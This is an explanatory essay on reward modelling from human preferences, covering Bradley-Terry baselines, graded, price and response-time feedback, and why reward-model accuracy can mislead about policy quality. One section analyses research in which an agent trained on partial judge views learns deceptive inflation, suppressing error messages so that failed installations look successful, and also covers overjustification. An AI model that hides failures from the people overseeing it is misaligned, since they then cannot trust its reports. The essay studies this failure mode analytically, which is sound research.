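When comparisons connect all the items in a set, one constraint fixes the zero point of their scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores add up to zero. But a preference dataset for a language model compares answers only within prompts, so each prompt has its own zero point, and 50,000 prompts leave 50,000 free constants. A neural network will still give each constant a value, but that value depends on how the network happens to generalise.

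### When the baseline cancels and when it matters

The baseline reward b(x) that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt does no harm in ordinary training. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the rewards for A and B affect the best policy's odds of giving A over B only through their difference, so adding b(x) to both leaves the policy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues note that their correction for bias lacks this property, because the coefficient they estimate for a feature such as length can change when the prompts' baselines change.

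Dropping the baseline can even be an advantage. Hard questions tend to get worse answers, and they may also get longer ones. If a judge scores answers one by one, length can then appear to lower quality when the difficulty of the question is the real cause. Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant.

The baseline matters whenever a developer uses the score by itself. The comparisons don't justify a rule such as "show the answer only if it scores above 3", which in the example would block a good explanation and let through a dangerous dose. Nor do they justify throwing out training examples below a cut-off, or using average scores to decide which topics a chatbot handles badly. Comparing two chatbots' average scores is safe if both answer the same prompts, since the baselines then cancel, but not if they answer different ones.

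Refusing is a special case because a refusal is also a response. If judges compared "I can't give a dose without knowing the child's weight" with answers C and D and chose the refusal, the reward model can learn that both answers are worse than no answer, with the refusal as the zero point for that prompt. If no pair included a refusal, its score is a guess, and training may lead the trained model to give C because judges preferred it to D.

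Baselines also fail to cancel in long conversations. The second prompt includes the first response, so a policy rewarded on the sum of its scores over the conversation can raise that sum by steering towards prompts whose baselines happen to be high.

Developers can put scores for different prompts on a common scale by asking for comparisons across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory requires both responses to answer the same prompt. It also argues that responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality, which makes the pairs easier to label correctly. That result depends on quality having a bell-shaped distribution and on judges being able to say whether a poem is better than a tax answer. Even if they can, adding the same constant to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so all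 the answers could still be bad. Ratings measure absolute quality directly, but they also reflect how generous or strict each judge is.

Letting judges skip pairs in which both options are bad can harm the trained policy. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who skipped any pair where both runs fell below a threshold. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs was at least as high as with a judge who answered everything, but the policy did far worse. Comparisons between bad options still show which is worse, and a policy encounters many bad options during training.

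### Failures the judge can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the judge sees only part of what the agent did. In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The judge reads a log, but the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace there.

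Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11. A failed one brings it to −4, or −4 − r if the agent hid the error. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the judge thinks the chance of a hidden failure is p, the run looks as if it is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p × (5 + r)

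Take r = 1 and a fairly trusting judge with p = 10%.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | One success | 0.4 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | One success, one error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | One success | 0.4 |

Of the two failures, the honest one is better by 1 point, but the hidden one looks better by 4.4, so under the Bradley-Terry model the judge picks it almost 99% of the time. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, always hiding errors is worth 3.0 on average and showing them is worth 3.5, but to the judge, hiding looks worth 5.7. Training therefore produces a policy that hides errors, without anyone intending it. Hiding an error stops being an advantage only if p, the judge's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, is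 above 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here.

A judge that suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. With p = 90%, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, while trying openly averages −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt installations that mostly fail, because stopping looks like a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the trick with the error messages deceptive inflation. They prove that if training on partial views produces a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policies look worse, then the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

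Other feedback formats have the same problem as binary choices. A judge who scored the logs out of 20 would still rate the hidden failure above the open one, and so would a user clicking thumbs up or down. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

Giving the learning algorithm a model of what the judge can see helps only partly. In four small tests with simulated judges, standard training never found the best policy. Training that used the judge's exact beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. Some of the needed information is missing from the judge's view. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so even a perfect model of the judge can't determine the value of each case separately. Real judges' beliefs are also much harder to write down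 than a single p.

These toy examples show how hiding can win, but not how often it does. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) and others in which training did produce misleading behaviour when evaluators saw only part of the work or had little time. Time matters because a judge who doesn't read a log of several thousand lines is in the same position as one who never received it. A developer could pay for some thorough inspections and combine them with a larger number of cheap judgements.

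Conversely, the judge can see something that is missing from the reward model's inputs. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, labels that depended on the food led to 97% success when the reward model's inputs included the food's position. Without that input, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without any information about the food.

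## Do graded answers, prices or response times recover the strength of preference?

To estimate how strong a preference is, a developer can ask the judge to grade it, ask how much money the better response would be worth, or infer it from how quickly the judge answered. Grades and prices can distinguish cases that choices can't. For example, a judge who rejects spelling errors as reliably as dangerous medical advice can still call fixing the spelling a slight improvement and removing the advice a large one.

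### Four ways to train on grades

Graded comparisons usually offer a short list of answers, such as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better", but developers don't always use all the grades they collect. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta collected four grades for its Llama 3 models, then merged the top two and discarded pairs with the lower two. This kept the clearest pairs but lost all labels on close pairs and the distinction between the top two grades.

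*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training on all the grades. Here g is the reward gap (the preferred response's reward minus the other's) and σ is the logistic function.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Values, from strongest grade to weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | −log σ(g − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss | −m × log σ(g) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
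| Soft label | −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Learned thresholds | −log [σ(b − g) − σ(a − g)] | a and b learned from the data |

HelpSteer2-Preference also tested fixed margins and the scaled loss. The margin values in the table come from the Llama 2 paper. A soft label turns each grade into a probability that the preferred response is better.

For the same pair, one of these losses can widen the reward gap while another narrows it. Suppose the reward model scores the responses 2 points apart in each of two pairs, and the judge called one winner "slightly better" and the other "significantly better".

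| | Slightly better | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin: loss at a gap of 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Fixed margin: effect of training | Widens the gap | Widens the gap, 2.7 times as strongly |
| Soft label: loss at a gap of 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Soft label: effect of training | Narrows the gap | Widens the gap slightly |
| Soft label: gap with the lowest loss | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With a fixed margin, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so no gap is optimal, even for a "slightly better" pair. Regularisation has to stop the gap from growing, as it does for ordinary binary labels. With the earlier example's penalty on squared gaps, the two gaps settle at 2.2 and 3.6 when λ is 0.1, and at 4.1 and 5.8 when λ is 0.01. The stronger preference gets the wider gap in both cases, but how much wider depends on the developer's settings.

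Soft labels give every grade a best gap, but the developer determines that gap by choosing the grade's probability. The judges' answers don't establish whether "significantly better" should mean 95% or 99%, and choosing 99% raises the best gap from 2.9 to 4.6.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the first three losses don't describe how people choose a grade. The fixed-margin loss, for example, can't be the negative logarithm of a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the "probabilities" it implies for the four grades in both directions add up to 1.87 instead of 1.

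### Learning where each grade begins

Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method. They assume that the judge forms an impression of the gap, equal to the true gap plus a logistic error, and then reports the grade whose range contains that impression. They fit the thresholds between these ranges together with the rewards.

Suppose a judge reports a tie when their impression of the gap is between −0.5 and 0.5, "slightly better" from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" from 1.5 to 3, and "much better" above 3. If the true gap is 2, the judge answers "much better" about 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and "tie" 11%, and prefers the wrong response 8% of the time. For a single "slightly better" answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, the middle of that range, and rises for larger gaps. A "much better" answer still sets no upper limit on the gap.

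The thresholds don't give the rewards an absolute scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already puts every training pair in the right range, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds together lowers the loss further, so without regularisation they grow without limit. They add a penalty on large thresholds, but the strength of the penalty then affects the scale. The ratios between thresholds are more meaningful. In the example, "much better" starts at a reward gap twice as wide as "better" does. But even these ratios depend on assuming that errors follow a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair.

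The team trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets of human comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels have seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They tested each reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The averages below cover all six combinations of model and dataset.

| Training method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times best, out of 12 |
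|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Learned thresholds, penalty for each one crossed | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric version requires "A is slightly better" to cover the same range of gaps as "B is slightly better". It did best overall, but it beat the best older method by only 1 to 2 points, and older methods scored highest on a third of the tests. The ranking of the older methods also differs between studies. Scaling beat the fixed margin in HelpSteer2-Preference, but in this study, with a smaller Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, the fixed margin beat scaling by 4.5 points on RewardBench.

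Afsharrad and colleagues also compared one symmetric model with one trained on plain binary choices. On RewardBench, the symmetric model made 282 errors, averaging 0.5 reward points, and the binary model made 433, averaging 3.8. The team concludes that the symmetric model's errors are much less severe, but the penalty on thresholds may have shrunk all the gaps between its rewards. Dividing every reward by 8 would divide a model's average error by 8 without changing any ranking.

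Both benchmarks test only the order of responses. A better test of strength is predicting the judge's grade on new pairs. On 448 held-out comparisons, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. The team also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the older losses. The best of these got 16% exactly right. Two of the three did worse than the 14% expected from picking one of the seven grades at random, so the thresholds may have been badly fitted, which would make the comparison unfair to the older losses.

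The researchers also shifted training labels by one level to imitate judges who use the scale differently. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. This is reassuring for developers whose judges grade inconsistently, but it also suggests that a reward model can do well on RewardBench without learning the grades accurately.

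### Ties and soft labels

Some methods, including HelpSteer2-Preference and *ResponseRank*, leave out ties, the weakest grade. But ties carry information that ordinary choices lack, because a tie pulls the two responses' rewards together, whereas a choice for A only pushes A's reward further above B's.

The half-vote convention from the 2017 experiments gives a tie a soft label of 0.5. Liu and colleagues extend this to five levels, with labels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for response A. Their central assumption is that, for any pair, the average label equals the share of people who prefer A.

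For example, suppose 80% of people prefer A. Judges with three options could answer "A" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time, which averages 0.8 if a tie counts as half (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). Binary judges would have to answer "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% to get the same average. The variance is 0.06 with ties and 0.16 without, so a reward model trained on the labels with ties has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise.

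They tested this on two small language models. A larger reward model supplied the probabilities, and a program turned them into binary, three-level or five-level labels, or passed them on unchanged. Finer labels gave more accurate reward models, both on similar data and on RewardBench. In a second experiment, they kept the number of pairs fixed and replaced some untied pairs with ties, which also improved the results up to a point.

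The program in these experiments was built to give labels that are right on average, so the results confirm that ties and fine grades help under that condition. Human judges' labels may not be right on average. Someone who avoids committing themselves could answer "tie" for most pairs, which would pull all the average labels towards 0.5.

Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades in the instructions by how many people would agree, so that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This makes the labels easier to use in a Bradley-Terry model, but they no longer measure strength of preference. An annotator who follows the instructions has to give the top grade to both the response without the spelling error and the response without the dangerous advice, because nearly everyone would prefer them.

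### Continuous scales for robot behaviour

A judge can also mark a point on a continuous scale between two options. Wilde, Bıyık, Sadigh and Smith developed this idea for robotics in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), where a person moves a slider towards the robot trajectory they prefer. *ResponseRank* cites their work as an example of the extra effort annotators need to state strength explicitly.

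Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected preferences between pairs of clips of simulated robots on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained the reward model with the soft-label loss and reported higher total rewards than with fixed choices of left, right or equal. They also trained a second model to predict some of the labels, which they say cut human input by up to 30%.

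Despite the title, a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels in their method. Its formula also doesn't measure strength of preference. If the left clip wins, the label is

0.5 + 0.5 × (left clip's reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1)

The label doesn't depend on the losing clip's reward. Suppose the rescaling maps rewards of 0 to 10 onto 0 to 1. A clip worth 9 that beats one worth 8.9 gets a label of 0.95, while a clip worth 2 that beats one worth 0 gets only 0.6. Minimizing the soft-label loss would push the predicted reward gap toward 2.9 in the first pair and 0.4 in the second, although the true gap is 20 times as large in the second. Any benefit must come from something other than information about the size of the gap, perhaps from information about how good the winning clip was.

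### When grades add only noise

More detailed answers can make a ranking worse. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study a simple ranking method in which each comparison adds points to one item's total and subtracts them from the other's. Every win is worth 1 point with binary answers, but with graded answers a slight win might be worth 1 and a strong win 3.

In their model, the probability that a comparison of A with B comes out at grade k, where a negative k means that B won, is proportional to

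exp[φ(γ) + ψ(k)] if k is positive, or exp[φ(−γ) + ψ(k)] if k is negative

Here γ is the true gap between the items, φ is an increasing function that controls how often the better item wins, and ψ controls how common each grade is. The gap affects which item wins, but once we know the winner, it has no effect on the grade, so a judge is just as likely to say "much better" about a tiny difference as about a huge one.

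Under this assumption, grades are noise, and they lower the signal-to-noise ratio (the squared average result divided by the variance of the results). Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons, and each win is equally likely to be slight (1 point) or strong (3 points).

| | Binary answers | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average points to A per comparison | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0.96 | 4.84 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.042 | 0.033 |
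| Chance that A isn't ahead after 100 comparisons (approximate) | 2.1% | 3.5% |

The grades double the average but multiply the variance by five, so a developer would need about 26% more graded answers to get the same reliability. The developer would need even more if most wins are slight and a few are worth many points, since one strong answer can then cancel several slight ones.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, binary answers always have a lower error rate than graded answers in this model, and that the ratio of the two error rates falls to zero. With fewer comparisons, graded answers sometimes did better in their simulations of two items.

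The result depends on the counting method as well as the model. A maximum-likelihood fit under the right model would ignore the size of the grades, because the size carries no information about the gap, and would reach the same estimates as a fit to the binary answers. The grades do harm only because the counting method treats them as meaningful numbers of points.

Ordinal regression assumes that "much better" makes up a larger share of A's wins as the true gap grows, whereas Xu and colleagues' model assumes the share is the same for every gap. With the earlier example thresholds, ordinal regression puts the share at 15% when the gap is 0.5, 33% when it is 2, and 75% when it is 4. A developer can test which assumption is closer to the truth by having judges grade some pairs several times. If "much better" is no more common on pairs where one response wins 90% of the time than on pairs where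 one wins 60% of the time, the grades are probably not worth using.

Xu and colleagues also used real data from MovieLens, where users rate films from 1 to 5. For each pair of popular films, they added up the differences between each user's two ratings and counted how many users rated each film higher. They used each total to predict which film other users would rate higher. The count predicted better, and its advantage was highly significant.

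However, this test favours counting, because it rewards predicting which film most users prefer, even if the minority's preference is much stronger. The theorems also concern only the order of the items. They imply that a developer who needs a ranking may do better without grades, but they don't show that binary answers reveal how far apart the items are.

### What is a better answer worth?

Grades have no units, so we can't assume that two "slightly better" improvements are worth one "better". Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that binary choices can't always identify the model a judge likes best, suggest using money, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They ask for willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one.

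If w is the price a person gives and g is the reward gap between the two responses, the loss for that comparison is (g − w)². Training therefore lowers a gap of 2 if the price is 1 and raises it if the price is 5. Different people's prices aren't on the same scale, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by that person's standard deviation. They prove that with unlimited accurate prices for every pair of responses, this method finds the best model available.

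Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience labeling for language models, judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses for about $15 an hour. They reported that giving a price took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. The prices often look sensible. In one pair, a labeler would pay 6.34 for a list of common data structures instead of a response that contained only the error message "#NAME?". In another, the price was 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

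The most direct test used two chatbots that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, labelers chose the better response and said how much they would pay for it. They then said which chatbot they preferred overall. If a labeler would pay 5 for the first chatbot's answer to a medical question and 1 for each of the second chatbot's answers to the other two prompts, the second chatbot wins two of the three choices, but the first has the higher total price, 5 to 2.

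Whitfill and Slocum compared direct preference optimization (DPO), trained on the choices, with a version trained on the prices. Across 401 cases, the price method selected the chatbot the labeler preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the choice method. In the 48 cases where the two methods selected different chatbots, the price method was right in 44 and the choice method in 16. These add up to more than 48 because both methods counted as right when the labeler liked the chatbots equally.

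This is good evidence that prices contain information about strength, because labelers' overall choices provide a check on them. It also shows that choices alone are usually enough, at least with three prompts. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, and because labelers who remembered their prices could have added them up before choosing a chatbot.

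The second experiment used a reward model as a simulated judge. One training method received the exact reward gap for each pair, while DPO received only the winner. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method with exact gaps achieved a 50% higher average reward. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that prices would be worth collecting even if they could get only a tenth as many prices as choices, although 2,000 steps is closer to a seventh of 14,000. More importantly, the simulated prices had no errors. The simulated choices had none either, so they lacked any information about strength that a human judge's mistakes might have provided.

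The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the real prices.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
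| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices hardly changed the total number of correct rankings, but more of them were on differences that people or Claude considered important and fewer were on differences in style. We would expect this if prices work as intended, because a model with limited capacity has to give up some accuracy on low-priced improvements to gain accuracy on high-priced ones.

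But the absolute results are poor. Both models ranked pairs barely better than chance, and some of the weighted scores are below 50%. The paper describes the gain on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, as winning almost 55% more battles, which means about two more wins in every hundred. Results also changed a lot with the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the price-trained model got 65% right and the choice-trained one 50%, but with a stronger penalty both got 34%. Swings this large suggest that the test was noisy, so its small differences aren't reliable. On benchmarks with factual answers, such as MMLU, the two models were about equal.

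### Problems with hypothetical prices

The payments in these experiments were hypothetical, so labelers may have exaggerated them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments didn't differ greatly, but that research covered ordinary goods, and people have little experience of paying for a better response. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the exaggeration if labelers exaggerate every price by the same factor, but the relative prices will still be wrong if they exaggerate more when a response mentions safety.

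The division also affects how much each labeler's preferences count. Suppose one labeler cares deeply about the differences between responses and another is nearly indifferent. After the division, both have the same spread of prices, so they have equal influence. Without the division, a labeler with more money to spend could dominate.

Five people are too few to represent a chatbot's users. Each training pair had a price from only one of them, and in a check where several labelers judged the same pairs, they agreed about 67% of the time. Prices, like choices, don't reflect flaws that the labeler doesn't notice.

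### Response times and agreement between judges

Asking labellers for a price or a grade takes extra time, while labelling software can record how long each decision took without adding to their work. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. But slow readers take longer over every pair, and long responses take everyone longer to read, so a ten-second difference may have nothing to do with strength of preference.

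*ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons:

1. The software groups the comparisons, for example by annotator.
2. Within each group, it sorts them from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. It adds an artificial item with a score of 0 at the end of the list.
4. It fits the reward gaps to this list with the Plackett-Luce model, so that faster answers get wider gaps and every gap is positive.

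Suppose an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another. One reward model gives the pairs reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 1.7. Both models predict the right winners with the same two gaps, so they have the same Bradley-Terry loss. Under *ResponseRank*, the observed order has a probability of 0.42 with the first model and 0.17 with the second, so training favours the first. The method uses only the order of the times, so a long pause can't produce an enormous outlier. If a group contains a single comparison, the loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss.

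The researchers also applied the method to other signs of strength. Some of these signals were simulated.

| Test | Signal | Origin of the signal | Result compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial items | Response time | Simulated | Matched it with 61% to 83% of the data |
| Robot and driving tasks | Difference in true total reward | Simulated | Generally better, often within the margin of error |
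| Chatbot responses | Response time | People | Poor |
| Chatbot responses | "Slight" or "clear" preference | People | 0.6 points better on RewardBench 2, not significant |
| Chatbot responses | Agreement among four annotators | People | 3.0 points better on RewardBench 2 |

In the tests with artificial items, each group had its own simulated speed. A method that predicted response times directly did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored these differences. This supports comparing times only within groups.

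In the tests on chatbot responses, which used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers, real response times didn't help, even when they were grouped by annotator and length. One likely reason is that annotators also had to rate each response on several qualities and write a justification, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Times might work better with a simpler interface, but the positive results so far come from simulations.

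Agreement between annotators gave the clearest improvement with real people, but it doesn't quite measure strength of preference. Four people can agree about a spelling error and split evenly over a question on which they all have strong opinions. The Bradley-Terry baseline also was not given the level of agreement. A soft label, such as 0.75 when three of four annotators prefer a response, might have captured much of the same benefit.

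Measuring agreement between annotators is also expensive. *ResponseRank* needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the baseline on RewardBench 2, but each pair needed four annotations. A developer who currently collects one label per pair would therefore have to pay for about 2.8 times as many labels.

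## Does predicting choices well make a good training reward?

Researchers can test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the item the judge picked. They can also train a policy on the model and measure how good the policy becomes. Most report accuracy because measuring it takes much less compute. *HelpSteer2-Preference* and *ResponseRank*, for example, compare training methods mainly by accuracy on versions of RewardBench. But a reward model with high accuracy can still produce a poor policy.

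### Same accuracy, different results

Suppose a chatbot's answers to a question are good half the time, dangerous one time in 1,000, and dull otherwise. A good answer is worth 1, a dull one 0 and a dangerous one −100. Two reward models each make one kind of mistake:

- Model R scores dangerous answers above all the others.
- Model S scores one good answer in 250 slightly below the dull ones.

Both models correctly order 99.6% of randomly drawn pairs of answers, excluding pairs of equal value. We can then use each model for best-of-N sampling, in which it picks the answer it scores highest out of N.

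| Answers to pick from | Chance that R picks a dangerous one | Average value with R | Average value with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.6% | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −8.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −63 | 1.00 |

With four answers to choose from, R still helps somewhat, because it scores good answers above dull ones. With more answers, the set is more likely to include a dangerous one, which R always scores highest. S's mistakes hardly matter, because the set nearly always contains another good answer.

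Reinforcement learning can have the same result. Suppose R gives dull answers a score of 0, good ones 1 and dangerous ones 3, and training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty strength τ is 1, the best policy under R and this penalty gives a dangerous answer about 1% of the time. If τ is 0.2, it gives one about 98% of the time.

A reward model can predict choices well and still be a poor training reward, partly because the binary format counts a misordered pair as one error whether the answers differ by 1 point or 100. Only about 20 of every 10,000 random pairs include a dangerous answer, so a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two. Optimising for the reward can then turn a one-in-a-thousand answer into the usual one. Grades or prices would show that mistakes on those 20 pairs are serious, but they can't help with a dangerous answer that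 nobody labelled.

### How quickly training reaches a rare error

Real training runs stop long before the policy reaches its theoretical optimum, and this gives some protection. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for training language models on a reward. In the simplest case they study, training changes an answer's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) at the rate

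π(y) × [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score. In the example, V starts at about 0.5. If we treat each type of answer as a single output, the logit for good answers grows at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the logit for dangerous ones at 0.001 × 2.5 = 0.0025, a hundred times more slowly. The chatbot would first learn to give good answers and only much later switch to dangerous ones.

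Shang and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, the policies trained on them stay close together for any fixed length of training. However, the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The proof also assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. In their model, raising one output's logit also raises the logits of outputs with similar features, so a dangerous answer that resembles good ones could become common faster than we would expect from its own probability alone.

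### Coverage and pessimism

One lucky label can also make a reward model badly wrong. Suppose response A beats B in 730 of 1,000 comparisons, which puts A's reward about 1 above B's. Response C is compared only once, with B, and happens to win. Maximum likelihood pushes C's reward as high as the fitting procedure allows. A greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, will therefore give C.

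A pessimistic method scores each response by its lowest plausible reward. For A, that is about 0.9 above B. For C, it is about 2.9 below B, because a response that bad would win one comparison in 20 against B. The pessimistic policy therefore gives A.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this difference can persist however much data the developer collects. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The fitted reward becomes more accurate on the kinds of pairs common in the data, so its accuracy on similar test pairs can look fine.

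The pessimistic guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons pin down the rewards that matter. Roughly, the bound on the shortfall is

estimation error × coverage coefficient

With d features and n comparisons, the estimation error shrinks like √(d/n). The coverage coefficient is small if the compared pairs differ in the features that distinguish the best policy's responses. For example, if the best responses are accurate and brief, the data needs to include pairs that differ in accuracy and pairs that differ in length. The data doesn't have to cover every bad response, because the pessimistic method lowers the scores of responses that the data barely covers.

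For a neural network, the exact method isn't practical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model is a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data covers. This is only a rough substitute, because the penalty depends on how often the starting model gives a response, not on how many labels that response has.

The failure comes from poor coverage combined with optimisation, so richer labels would reduce it but not eliminate it. Zhu and colleagues note that full rankings don't close the gap between greedy and pessimistic policies. Ratings would limit the damage from a single label, since 7 out of 10 can't imply an enormous reward. But pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm receives numerical rewards and caution is still needed about actions that rarely appear in the data.

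### Labels from the start of training

Christiano and colleagues saw endless volleys in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, which is a practical example of poor coverage. Careless judging can't explain the result, because a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels.

The team's explanation is that the policy's behaviour changes as it learns. The comparisons cover only the early policy's behaviour, so the reward model later has to score situations it has never seen. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned much more from the early clips about losing points than about scoring them. A policy that optimises this partial reward has no incentive to end a rally.

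In the normal setup, the team kept collecting labels, but the labeling rate roughly halved each time the number of time steps doubled. With this schedule, 3,300 labels from the program were enough for a Pong agent to match, or come close to, one trained on the true reward. These were the same kind of binary labels, so the format wasn't the problem. Numerical scores for the early clips would have had the same gap, because winning shots that are missing from the data can't be scored.

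### Training a second policy on the same reward

Collecting labels throughout training helps the policy that produces the clips, but the resulting reward model may still be unable to train a new policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing learned rewards and using them to train new policies from scratch. A developer might do this to try a better algorithm or a different network.

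In their main test, on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, they varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. More training between rounds made the original policies better and the new policies worse.

The likely reason is that the judge saw different clips. With 1 million steps of training, the clips ranged from poor to good running, but with 8 million, most showed a robot that already ran well. A new policy starts out flailing, and the 8-million-step dataset has few comparisons that show which sort of flailing is closest to running. The original policy got past that stage early, while the labels still covered it.

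McKinney and colleagues found a related problem in a small grid world with two rooms connected by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside room. A single reward network sometimes gave unlabelled places outside a higher reward than anything inside, an error the researchers call a "reward delusion". New policies then went to those places, and some earned almost no true reward. Averaging the rewards from five networks reduced these errors, because the networks tended to make them in different places. With the average as the reward, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

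These are simple environments with simulated judges, and the effect of extra training didn't appear in the grid world, so that effect may depend on the task. In both cases the cause seems to be poor coverage in the data, which optimising a new policy exposes. Collecting scores instead of choices probably wouldn't fix this. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Reddy and colleagues in which rewards learned from numerical feedback also failed to generalise when the data lacked informative trajectories. A more direct remedy would be to keep adding clips of clumsy behaviour after the policy has improved.

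### The spread of rewards and the speed of learning

A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still train a policy very slowly. Suppose a policy gives good and dull answers about equally often and almost never writes nonsense. Two reward models rank these three kinds of answer in the same order.

| | Good | Dull | Nonsense | Variance for this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide model | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
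| Narrow model | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.0025 |

The variance is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward. The formula for logits implies that a good answer gains on a dull one at a rate proportional to the gap between their rewards. The policy therefore takes ten times as long to learn from the narrow model, which uses nearly all of its range to separate nonsense from everything else. That distinction is almost useless for training this policy.

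*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the reward across the policy's outputs. Cutting the variance to a hundredth makes this lower bound about 4.6 times as long. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. For example, the narrow model's rewards would vary widely for a policy that often writes nonsense, and that policy would quickly learn to stop.

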